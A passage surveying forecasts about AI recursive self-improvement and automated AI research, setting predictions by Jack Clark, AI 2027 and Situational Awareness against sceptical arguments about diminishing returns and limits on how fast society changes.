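Others expect more. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a chance of over 60% that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, and said he expected the trend to speed up further. Whitfill and Wu cite two influential essays by former OpenAI researchers that predict recursive self-improvement will lead to superintelligence. *AI 2027* predicts this by 2027, and *Situational Awareness* by the end of the decade. Willison (2026) quotes a statement, apparently from Anthropic, on how this might work. It predicts that Claude will find "compute multipliers" entirely by itself, and that the number of these improvements, which get more out of the same hardware, will grow "faster and faster".

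Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons for doubt. A fully automated research process can still slow down if ideas get harder to find, so Clark's prediction could come true without an explosion. Efficiency gains may also fail to multiply. If training has two stages that use equal computing power and AI can improve only one, even an unlimited improvement in that stage at most doubles overall efficiency. They expect the biggest gains where results are easy to verify, such as making code run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. AI could therefore improve much faster at mathematics and software than at work that is hard to grade.

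Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and want better evidence about the prospects of recursive self-improvement. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast society is transformed more than progress in AI capabilities does, and they reject the view that a superintelligence would simply remove such limits. Their position mainly concerns what happens outside the laboratory, so it is compatible with very fast progress inside one. Anthropic agrees with them to a surprising extent, noting that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.
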